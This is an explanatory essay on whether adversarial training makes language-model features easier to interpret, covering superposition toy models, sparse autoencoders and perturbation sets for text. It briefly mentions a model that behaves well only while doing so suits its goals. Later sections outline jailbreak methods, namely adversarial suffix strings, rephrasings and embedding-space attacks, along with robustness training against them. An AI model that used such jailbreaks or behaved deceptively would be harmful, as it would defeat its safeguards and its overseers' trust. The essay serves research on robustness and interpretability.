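# Testing whether adversarial training makes language model features easier to interpret: obstacles and experimental designs

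## What the question asks and why image networks raised it

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs altered to make it fail. Researchers developed it as a defence, since networks trained on such inputs are harder to fool. In image recognition, it had the side effect of making networks' internal features easier for people to understand, along with the gradients that show how each pixel affects the output. If the same were true of language models, the networks behind chatbots, it would help interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Whether it is true is not yet known and is hard to test.

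### Terms

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, "unreadable" might become "un" and "readable". The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million adjustable weights and uses 768 numbers for each embedding.

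The model's layers transform these numbers step by step, and the intermediate results are its activations. At the token "bank", the activations in a middle layer depend on whether the earlier words were about rivers or loans. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this passage is about money". Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but this causes some interference between the features. It also means that a single activation rarely stands for a single feature.

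A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to separate the features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers hope that a person who reads the texts on which one direction is active will find something in common, such as a mention of a currency. Elimadi (2026) ran the closest test so far of the question on a language model, training sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 12,288 directions and used about 32 of them to rebuild each token's 768 activations.

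A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, the prompt "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" should continue with "Anna". In Elimadi's tests, GPT-2 Small ranked the right name above the other on 99.7% of prompts of this kind. The model has 156 components and 32,491 connections when drawn as a graph. A circuit for this task would be a much smaller set of connections that still produces "Anna" when the other connections carry values from a prompt with the names swapped.

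An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model makes a mistake or its loss (a measure of its error) rises sharply. The change can be too faint to notice in a photograph, and in text it may be a single word. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model from Google, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, then attacked it. One attack finds the word whose removal most changes the model's prediction and replaces it with a similar word. This attack succeeded on 82.1% of the reviews in one collection.

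### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average *worst-case* loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the right answer, which is a label for an image classifier and the next token for a language model. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the perturbation set $\Delta$ of all allowed changes. $L$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on the changed input, so the inner "max" picks the allowed change that gives the highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over examples drawn from the training data, and the outer "min" selects the weights that make the average lowest.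 Without the "max" and the $\delta$, the formula describes ordinary training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a gradient step to raise the loss and then returns the input to the allowed set. The attack has to run again for every batch of data, because an input change that caused an error earlier in training may have no effect once the weights have changed. A comparison needs a standard model, trained without the inner maximum, and a robust model of the same design, trained with it.

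The formula does not specify $\Delta$. For images, a natural choice is the set of all pixel changes whose total size stays below a small limit $\varepsilon$. People do not react to changes that small, so a network that learns to ignore them becomes a little more like a human viewer.

### The evidence from image networks

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from that last idea in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They trained standard and robust versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and compared the activations in the next-to-last layer, which they call the representation $R(x)$ of an image $x$.

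Engstrom and colleagues first tested inversion. They took a source photograph $x_1$ and a target photograph $x_2$ and altered the source by gradient descent to minimize the distance between their representations, $\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$. With the standard model this was easy, and the altered picture still looked like the source. Two images that no person would confuse can therefore have almost the same representation. With the robust model the altered picture came to resemble the target, even when the target belonged to a class absent from the training data. They also limited the size of $\delta$. A small limit was enough to match the target's representation in the standard model, but in the robust model the limit had to far exceed the $\varepsilon$ used in training. The effect of adversarial training therefore extends well beyond the small changes that the training covered.

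The other main experiment changed an image to raise one chosen coordinate of the representation. With the standard model, the results mostly looked like the starting image or like abstract texture. With the robust model, they contained recognisable things, such as stripes and red limbs, and raising a given coordinate tended to produce the same thing whatever the starting image. The experiment added no constraint favouring natural-looking images. Earlier researchers had used such constraints to get attractive pictures out of standard networks, which made it hard to know how much of a picture came from the network and how much from the constraint.

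Robust networks also differ from standard ones in their input gradients. If one starts from a photograph of a dog and repeatedly follows the gradient that raises the score for "cat", the photograph turns grainy on a standard network but begins to look like a cat on a robust one. Gradients that look to people like meaningful changes to an image are called perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, credited their discovery in adversarially trained networks to three earlier papers, including Engstrom's, and asked whether adversarial training was necessary. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many copies of the input with random noise added. Their main network was trained on noisy images without adversarial examples, and its gradients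 were also perceptually aligned. With heavy noise, following the gradient tended to produce one coherent object, while with light noise it produced parts of the object scattered across the image.

This suggests that the effect is a general property of robust classifiers. Kaur and colleagues interpreted it that way but left the cause open. However, they followed the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which they estimated by averaging over 20 noisy copies, and averaging may itself clean up a gradient. Random noise may also produce some of the effect without an attacker, which is more useful to know when planning a test on text.

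Other image studies offer similar evidence. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) cites one by Zhang and Zhu in which explanations of robust networks followed an object's overall shape, while those of standard networks followed its texture. Most of this evidence is pictures that readers have to judge by eye, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, pointed out.

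A later study, *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect. It is closer to a language-model experiment because it began with a finished model, OpenAI's CLIP, which maps pictures and captions to vectors in a shared space. The researchers left the caption half unchanged and trained the image half for two more passes through ImageNet, a standard photo collection. At each training step, a ten-step PGD attack looked for a change of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel that would move the image's vector away from where the original CLIP had put it. The training then adjusted the image half to bring the vector back toward that position.

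They then counted concept detectors, neurons that respond to one concept a person could name, and found 42 before the fine-tuning and 159 after. The increase is striking but hard to interpret, because the paper does not state which layer the neurons come from or how well a neuron must match a concept to count, and the count can depend heavily on that threshold. The comparison model, the original CLIP, also did not get the two extra passes through ImageNet, so the attack is not the only difference between the models.

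The results for saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter most to an output, have a different problem. Gong and colleagues show mathematically that their training is approximately ordinary training plus a penalty that drives most entries of the input gradients towards zero, so it rewards sparse, tidy gradient maps almost directly. After fine-tuning, the hottest point of a plain gradient map fell on the right object in 71% of images, up from 26%. With Grad-ECLIP, an explanation method built for CLIP, the figure rose only from 86.6% to 87.4%, so a better method already revealed most of what the fine-tuning brought out.

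The study also included a small test with people, which is rare in this literature. Twenty participants saw a photograph with four unlabelled heat maps and chose the one they thought belonged to the true class. Fine-tuning barely changed their score on images the model had classified correctly (73% before, 74% after), but raised it from 40% to 65% on images the model had misclassified. Chance was 25%. There were only five images in each condition, and participants often picked the sparsest map. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's average accuracy on image datasets not used in the fine-tuning from 73% to 61%, or to 70% with a much weaker attack.

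A robust network can have clearer features and still classify images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched the human choice about half the time. The average was almost bound to be near half, because each choice agreed with exactly one classifier in the pair, but the similar scores show that none of the four was closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. The study examined the labels that models give, not whether their features are readable, but it is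 a reason not to treat "robust" and "human-like" as one property.

### From images to language

The extension to language models began as a suggestion in a comment on a LessWrong post, *some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*. The post listed several reasons for the method, such as exposing a model that has learned a shortcut or one that behaves well only while doing so suits its goals. The commenter added interpretability to the list, pointed to the work by Engstrom and colleagues, and was "curious about similar phenomena when adversarially training language models".

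Casper, an AI safety researcher, went further in his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. He recommended latent adversarial training, in which the attacker alters a network's internal activations rather than its input, and expected it to have most or all of the benefits of ordinary adversarial training. He had listed more interpretable networks among those benefits, based mostly on image studies. His example for language models was to train one never to produce certain phrases, even under attack. That would test control over the model's behaviour but would not show whether its features had become easier to interpret.

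An early hint from text comes from Altinisik and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, with and without adversarial changes to the embeddings. They looked at the words that most strongly activated the neurons associated with each label and concluded that the robust models had more "focused" neurons. Across the eight labels they report, 48 of 73 words fitted the label in their better robust model, against 33 of 71 in the standard one. But results varied widely between labels, and for past-tense verbs five out of five words fitted in the standard model and none in the robust one. The sample is too small to do much more than justify a proper experiment.

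Such an experiment faces five obstacles that image researchers mostly avoided. First, text is discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The attacker must choose among substitutes instead, and if each word of a 20-word sentence has five, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible versions. Second, gradients can be computed for embeddings, but they are lists of numbers in which nobody can see a recognisable object. Third, training takes longer because every step includes an attack. In the BERT experiments, a fine-tuning run that normally took 79 minutes took 158 with altered embeddings and between about 1,500 and 1,600 with a search over substitute words. Fourth, most researchers have to start from a model that someone else has already trained, as Elimadi did with GPT-2 Small, and its features may already be fixed before the first attack. Fifth,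 interpretability scores are unreliable. If a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a robust model's activations more accurately, this shows that the activations are easier to compress, but a person may still be unable to understand the features it finds.

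## Turning the claim into predictions that can fail

"More interpretable" covers at least four claims about a robust model, and each needs its own test:

- **Readable gradients:** a person who looks at the input gradient can tell which parts of the input matter to the output.
- **Easier decomposition:** a sparse autoencoder of a given size, using a given number of directions per token, rebuilds the activations with less error.
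- **Easier labelling:** people who see examples that activate a feature can name what the examples share and predict which new ones will activate it.
- **Smaller circuits:** fewer connections are enough to reproduce a behaviour at a given faithfulness, which is the share of the behaviour that survives when only the circuit is left intact.

Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose a layer stores two features, each on its own neuron. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees and let the next layer rotate them back, the network's outputs and input gradients stay the same, but each neuron now responds to both features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rotation to distinguish mixed neurons from superposition, since the two directions are still at right angles. Gradients can therefore be readable when neurons are not, and a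 change in the number of readable neurons, such as the increase that Gong and colleagues found in CLIP, could come partly from rotation.

A feature can also become easier to label while its label becomes less informative. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and robust versions of three image classifiers. As a whole, the robust classifiers relied more on shape, but their individual neurons often detected fewer types of input and shifted from objects towards textures and colours. The equivalent in a language model would be features for single words replacing features for topics.

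Labels are weak evidence. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which the examples that most activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activated a trained neuron. Testing labels properly also takes many people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 participants on 767 units in nine vision models, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50.

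A clear label also doesn't show that the model relies on the feature. Shi and colleagues describe neurons that detect French text in two language models. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment, the robust model's activations were easier to decompose, but whether its circuit was smaller depended on how faithful the circuit had to be.

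An experimenter therefore has to choose among the four claims before seeing the results. Having a mechanism in mind helps, because it implies which measurements should change, in which direction and under what conditions. The main candidate mechanism is superposition.

### How small overlaps add up

Superposition forces some feature directions to overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap. If so, adversarial training should tend to reduce the overlap, which would make the features easier to separate.

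Most of the evidence comes from a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. In the version used here, 100 features pass through 20 dimensions:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The input $x$ is a list of 100 numbers, one for the value of each feature. The matrix $W$ compresses them into 20 numbers, $h$, and its transpose expands them again. The model then adds a bias $b$ to each result, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. Training makes the output $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible. Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction assigned to feature $i$, so researchers can measure every overlap exactly, which they cannot do in a real network. For a single feature, the output is:

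$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term carries the feature's own value, and the sum is interference from the other features. In 20 dimensions, the directions of up to 20 features could all be at right angles, which would make the sum zero. For 100 directions of length 1, a bound from Shi and colleagues implies that the squared overlaps total at least $100\times(100-20)/20 = 400$. There are 9,900 ordered pairs of features, so a typical overlap is at least $\sqrt{400/9900}\approx 0.2$.

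The model can tolerate this if features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions (an antipodal pair), so $h = x_1 - x_2$. A positive $h$ indicates the first feature and a negative $h$ the second, and the model makes errors only when both are active. When more features share the space, a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference.

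To see how an attack gets past the bias, suppose that every overlap is either 0.2 or −0.2 and every bias is −0.2. One feature has the value 1 and the other 99 are zero. Take one of those 99, feature A, which overlaps with the active feature by 0.2. It receives interference of 0.2, the bias cancels it, and the output for A is correctly zero. (The bias has a price, since the active feature reads 0.8 instead of 1.)

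Now an attacker changes every feature except A by 0.01, raising those that overlap positively with A and lowering those that overlap negatively. Each change adds $0.01\times0.2 = 0.002$ to the output for A, but together the 99 changes raise it from 0 to 0.198. The whole change has a length of only $0.01\times\sqrt{99}\approx 0.1$, a tenth of the length of the input. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.02. Without overlaps, a change of length 0.1 could raise the output for A by at most 0.1, and only by changing A itself.

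Overlap therefore roughly doubles the effect the attacker can have. If the directions are spread as evenly as possible and the attacker can also change A, the exact factor is $\sqrt{100/20}\approx 2.2$. In this arrangement, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of features per dimension.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions in this toy model. They first varied the amount of superposition by training 30 models on data of different sparsity, ranging from every feature being active on every input to each feature being active on a tenth of inputs. They then attacked each model with a single gradient step 10% as long as the average input.

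Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable. When the attacks were calculated directly from $W$, the correlation was about 0.99. However, changing the sparsity also changes the models' test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against the trend they found.

They then changed robustness by training new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, the robust models had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined closely, the standard model had about twice the average interference of the robust one. This second experiment is better evidence for our question because they changed the training method while holding sparsity fixed.

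Two results do not fit a simple link between vulnerability and the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs, and robust models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of directions are easier to attack than others. A robust language model might therefore rearrange its features without representing fewer of them.

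In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because no one knows how to set the level of superposition in a trained image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several versions of ResNet18, a small image classifier, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of four sizes, including zero. For any given number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust models' activations with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but Shi and colleagues point to untested confounds in the measure.

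In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated an average of 126 autoencoder directions, and images altered by PGD activated 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work by slightly activating many features. But an autoencoder might need more directions for any activations unlike those it was trained on, and a weaker, single-step attack raised the average only to 128.

### Which features disappear

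*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), published a month before the GPT-2 experiment, proposes that robust toy models have less superposition because they stop representing some features. Elimadi trained standard and robust models at four levels of sparsity, with each feature inactive on 78% to 90% of inputs, and counted a feature as dropped if its column in $W$ was shorter than 0.01. The robust model dropped more features than the standard model at every level.

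A second experiment tested which features the models drop. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6.0, to make them "robust", and those of the other 70 by 0.2, to make them "non-robust". The robust model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels, while the standard model dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is perfect, but the amplitudes largely explain it. The attack's length was 10% of the average input's length, which comes almost entirely from the strong features. When features are inactive on 90% of inputs, the average input has a length of about 9.4, so the attack can change an input by about 0.9. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so this is several times the change needed to erase one or to make an absent one appear present. The robust model therefore gains little by representing weak features. Leaving them out also adds little to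 the loss, because errors are squared and missing a strong feature adds 900 times as much as missing a weak one. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features too weak to survive the attack. It cannot show that the features a language model loses would be unreliable or hard to interpret, because "non-robust" only means small in the toy model.

The first experiment avoids this problem because all its features had the same strength, and the dropped features also seemed to interfere more with the others. But Elimadi rescaled the columns of $W$ before measuring interference. A column shorter than 0.01 may be little more than a remnant of training, so its direction may mean little.

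Sparsity is a greater obstacle to extending the result to language. Elimadi excluded toy models whose features were inactive on at least 98% of inputs, because both the standard and the robust model then represented every feature. Gorton and Lewis's toy models had features that were inactive on at most 90% of inputs. In the GPT-2 experiment, the autoencoder settings made the average direction inactive on 99.7% of tokens. The comparison is loose, because Elimadi chose those settings and GPT-2 Small has far more dimensions than the toy model. But if real language features are that sparse, the toy experiment with equal features gives no reason to expect a robust model to drop any.

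### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculated each direction's share, $p_i$, of the total activation over many inputs. They then defined the number of effective features as the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

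$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If four directions each account for a quarter of the activation, $F$ is 4. If one accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2, so directions that are rarely or weakly active add little to $F$. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives the measure of superposition. On 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights.

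Bereska and colleagues then trained image classifiers against PGD attacks of increasing strength. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The classifiers were fully connected networks with 8 to 512 hidden units, convolutional networks with 8 to 64 filters, and ResNet-18 at a quarter to twice its usual width. The tasks had from two to ten classes.

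With two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features to up to twice the starting level. With ten classes, it could lower the number by up to 60%, particularly in early layers. Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two simple datasets, gave larger reductions than MNIST. Increasing network width had the opposite effect to increasing task difficulty. Among networks with one hidden layer, the narrowest lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes.

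In ResNet-18, adversarial training cut the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the late layers. The increase in the late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its usual width. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network adds features for defense if it has spare capacity and otherwise has to prune them.

This result may be compatible with that of Gorton and Lewis, who also studied ResNet-18, although the two seem to contradict each other. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the ImageNet networks may have had less spare capacity. The two papers also used different measures, and activations can be easier to reconstruct even when more directions contribute to them. Neither paper applied both measures to the same models.

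The capacity account also has gaps. In tasks with three classes, mild adversarial training raised the number of effective features and stronger training lowered it, which Bereska and colleagues could not explain. The evidence was also weaker for fully connected networks than for convolutional ones. In a separate experiment, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut the number of effective features by up to half without any attacks. A lower count in a robust language model alone would therefore not show that the attacks caused it.

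It is hard to know in advance whether adversarial training will make a language model lose or gain features. Predicting the next token is much harder than telling ten kinds of clothing apart, so a model as small as GPT-2 Small probably has little spare capacity and should lose features. A much wider model trained on the same text should lose fewer, or even gain some. Bereska and colleagues measured effective features in a small language model, Pythia-70M, but did not train it adversarially.

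If adversarial training can add features, having fewer features cannot be the general reason robust networks look more interpretable. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust networks may replace shortcut features with richer ones closer to human concepts, or that interpretability may improve only where capacity is scarce. The first possibility would make features easier to label without making activations easier to decompose.

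### Attacks that follow the overlaps

All these accounts assume that attackers exploit interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this by predicting the attacks themselves. In their toy classifier, a matrix $W_e$ compresses the input into a few dimensions, and each class $c$ has a direction $w_c$ from which the model reads its score. To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, the most efficient small change is:

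$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

An attacker can also use the part of the input that belongs to a class other than $j$ or $k$, if that class's direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$. Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD, which does not use this formula, and compared its attacks with the predicted ones. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles) was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

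They then trained vision transformers, image classifiers built like language models, with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted well how an attack would affect the other classes (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. But according to Shi and colleagues, the transformers' resistance to attack stayed low whatever the layer's width, so something besides overlap at the output must make them vulnerable, perhaps overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They did not study how adversarial training affects the overlaps.

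They also found that ordinary training settings can change how closely attacks follow the overlaps. In transformers without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. A standard and a robust language model trained with different weight decay could therefore differ in interference for reasons unrelated to adversarial training.

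This account is the easiest to test in a language model, because researchers can read the output directions from the weights. There is one direction for every token in the vocabulary, and they greatly outnumber the dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, has more than 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. For features in the middle layers, researchers depend on a sparse autoencoder, and they disagree about whether its error measures superposition at all.

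### Predictions for a language model

Less superposition should make activations easier to decompose, and it may make features easier to label. It does not imply that gradients become readable or that circuits shrink, since a model with fewer features could still spread a behaviour over many components. The table therefore mostly concerns decomposition and labels. The predictions extend results from toy models and image classifiers, and the papers did not test them on language models.

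| Account | Prediction for a language model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness reduces superposition (Gorton and Lewis) | The stronger the attacks in training, the less feature directions overlap and the more easily activations decompose. | The model becomes more robust but overlap does not fall, or overlap falls just as much in a control that is not robust. |
| Robust models drop weak features (Elimadi, toy models) | The robust model lacks some of the standard model's features, mainly those that an allowed attack can erase. | The missing features are no easier to erase than the ones that remain, or none are missing. |
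| The effect depends on capacity (Bereska and colleagues) | Effective features fall in a small model. In wider models trained on the same text, they fall less or rise. | The fall is as large or larger in wider models. |
| Attacks exploit interference (Stevinson and colleagues) | An attack that raises one token's score also shifts the scores of unrelated tokens, in line with the overlaps between their output directions. | The shifts are unrelated to the overlaps. |
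| Robust neurons detect simpler things (Chen and colleagues) | More features respond to single words or punctuation, and fewer to topics or meanings. | Features become easier to label with no loss of abstract ones. |

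## Choosing which changes to a text the model must withstand

All of these predictions depend on the perturbation set, because adversarial training teaches a model to ignore whatever changes the set contains. For images, a small limit on pixel changes gives the attacker a continuous space to search and keeps the correct label the same. No standard perturbation set for text has both properties.

### Why text has no faint changes

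GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with no intermediate values between them, so the smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole token. Even one such edit can reverse the meaning, as when "now" replaces "not" in "the bridge is not safe". Training a model to give the same answer for both sentences teaches it to ignore an important difference in meaning.

This may already have happened in the BERT experiments. Altinisik and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 85.3% to between 83.6% and 84.6% in the versions trained on word swaps. On Yelp reviews, which were not in the training data, it fell from 87.1% to between 80.4% and 83.6%. They attribute the drops to swaps that changed a review's sentiment while the training kept the old label.

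Next-token prediction makes the problem worse because an edit often changes the best next word, whereas it usually leaves a favourable review favourable. "She poured the tea into a" probably continues with "cup". If "wine" replaces "tea", "glass" is a better continuation, and training the model to keep predicting "cup" teaches it to rely less on what was poured. Each token is also the target for the previous prediction, so editing a token changes that target too.

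Elimadi avoided the second difficulty by changing only the embeddings and keeping the original tokens as the answers. The first difficulty remains, because a shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any word and has no correct continuation. Keeping the original answers assumes that they still apply after the shift, which is plausible if the shift is small.

### Character edits and word swaps

Two perturbation sets stay within real text:

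$$\Delta_{\text{edit}}(x)=\{x' : \mathrm{edits}(x,x')\le k\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{swap}}(x)=\{x' : x'_i\in S(x_i)\ \text{for every } i\}$$

The first set contains every text that an attacker can reach by inserting, deleting or replacing at most $k$ characters. In the second, $S(x_i)$ lists the permitted substitutes for word $i$, including the word itself. Experimenters usually limit the number of swaps as well.

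A typo rarely changes the meaning for a reader, but it can change the tokens completely. "Unreadable" might be two tokens, while "unraedable" might be four fragments that rarely appear together in the model's training data. Training on typos should teach the model to recover the intended word, probably in its early layers. Features for whole words might then replace features for word fragments, but there is little reason to expect clearer features for topics or meanings.

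Word swaps could affect more of the model, depending on how good the lists of substitutes are. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes SAFER, a method that takes a word's nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors, which represent words by the words that appear near them. "Cheap" and "expensive" appear in similar contexts, so lists built this way can contain opposites. One of the attacks on BERT took its synonyms from vectors that other researchers had adjusted to push opposites apart.

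Since there are too many combinations of substitutes to check, most attacks rank the words by their gradients or by the effect of removing them, then try substitutes one word at a time. Others use genetic algorithms or similar searches.

A model that withstands good synonym swaps has learned, as people have, that "doctor" and "physician" mean nearly the same thing. Separate features for the two words might merge into one for the concept, which would be easier to label. Of the perturbation sets, synonym swaps give the most direct reason to expect more readable features. The model might also lose features for tone, since "physician" is more formal than "doctor".

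### Added strings and rephrasings

Much of the recent work on adversarial training for language models concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a chat model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. For the present purpose they matter only as perturbation sets. One kind adds a string $s$ of $m$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$ to the request:

$$\Delta_{\text{string}}(x)=\{x\,;\,s \;:\; s\in V^m\}$$

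The semicolon joins the two texts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, too many to test, so attackers use approximate searches, which are slow.

The original request remains intact, so the right answer doesn't change. To use this set for next-token prediction, an experimenter would have to put the string before a passage and count only the loss on the passage. The model would learn to disregard irrelevant context. This might remove features that respond to odd strings, but it puts little pressure on the features for ordinary text. The robustness does seem to generalise to other added strings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which training on short strings protected models against much longer ones.

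Another kind of jailbreak rewrites the whole request. *MixAT* (2025) denotes the set of all rephrasings of $x$ by $\mathcal{R}(x)$. Nobody can list this set, so in practice experimenters use the rephrasings that another language model produces, and they have to rely on that model to preserve the meaning. Like training on synonym swaps, training on these rephrasings should favour features for meaning over features for wording, but across whole sentences.

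### Balls around token embeddings

The cheapest option leaves the text alone and shifts its embeddings. If $E(x_i)$ is the embedding of token $i$, the attacker replaces it with $E(x_i)+\delta_i$:

$$\Delta_{\text{ball}}=\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n) : \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\}$$

Each token's embedding can move anywhere within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and PGD can search this space as easily as it searches pixels. Elimadi set the radius at 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding norm in each minibatch. The attack started at a random point in each token's ball and took ten gradient steps, each a quarter of the radius. It changed every token's embedding except that of GPT-2's end-of-text token, before the model added position embeddings.

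A radius of 10% may sound large enough to turn one word into another, but it almost never is. Suppose two tokens have embeddings $a$ and $b$ of the same length $r$, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. The squared distance between them is $\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\,a\cdot b = 2r^2-2r^2c$, so:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert = r\sqrt{2-2c}$$

At $c=0.5$ the distance is $r$, ten times the radius of the ball. At $c=0.9$ it is $0.45r$. The ball contains $b$ only if $\sqrt{2-2c}\le 0.1$, which requires $c\ge 0.995$, or an angle of less than six degrees. Allowing $b$ to have a different length hardly changes this threshold.

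Some tokens may be exceptions. Because Elimadi based the radius on the average embedding length, a token with an embedding half that long gets a ball whose radius is 20% of the embedding's own length, which lowers the threshold to 0.98 for an equally short neighbour. Some very rare tokens may also lie unusually close together because training hardly changed their embeddings. Before adversarial training, an experimenter can find all these cases by computing the distance from each token to its nearest neighbour.

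Apart from these exceptions, the model trains on points that no text produces. Attacks found among such points may also fail when converted to text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that an optimised embedding lost its effect when the nearest real tokens replaced it.

The same geometry may also let the model become robust without changing most of its features. Two balls of radius $0.1r$ do not touch unless $c$ is at least 0.98, so a shifted embedding usually remains closest to its original token. The first layers could learn to move it at least partly back, and the later layers could stay the same. To check for this, experimenters can compare the activations for clean and attacked text layer by layer. If the difference has mostly disappeared by the second layer, a change in the features of layer 8 needs another explanation.

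However, the ball fits the superposition account well. In the toy model, an attacker succeeded by combining many tiny changes that all pushed the same way, and an embedding attack can adjust all 768 numbers of every token at once. Elimadi's ten-step attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 nats (natural-log units), which typically divides the probability of the right token by about five. For the most robust model, the increase was 0.36 nats, a factor of about 1.4. If overlapping features cause this weakness, training on the ball should reduce the overlap, most directly in the early layers. This training does not teach the model anything that people know about language, since people never see embeddings.

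### Whether embedding robustness carries over to text

The mismatch would matter less if training on shifted embeddings also protected a model against changes to real text. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that it did for chat models. They fine-tuned five models with between 2 and 7 billion weights to refuse harmful requests while an attack shifted the embeddings by 5% to 10% of their average length. They then tested the models on 40 requests with three jailbreaks made of real text, one that used added strings and two that used more varied prompts. All the models became more robust on average, and a version of Phi-3-Mini resisted every attack in the main tests. Another of the models, Gemma, became no more robust when fine-tuned in the same way without the attacks, so the improvement came from the attacks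 rather than the fine-tuning alone.

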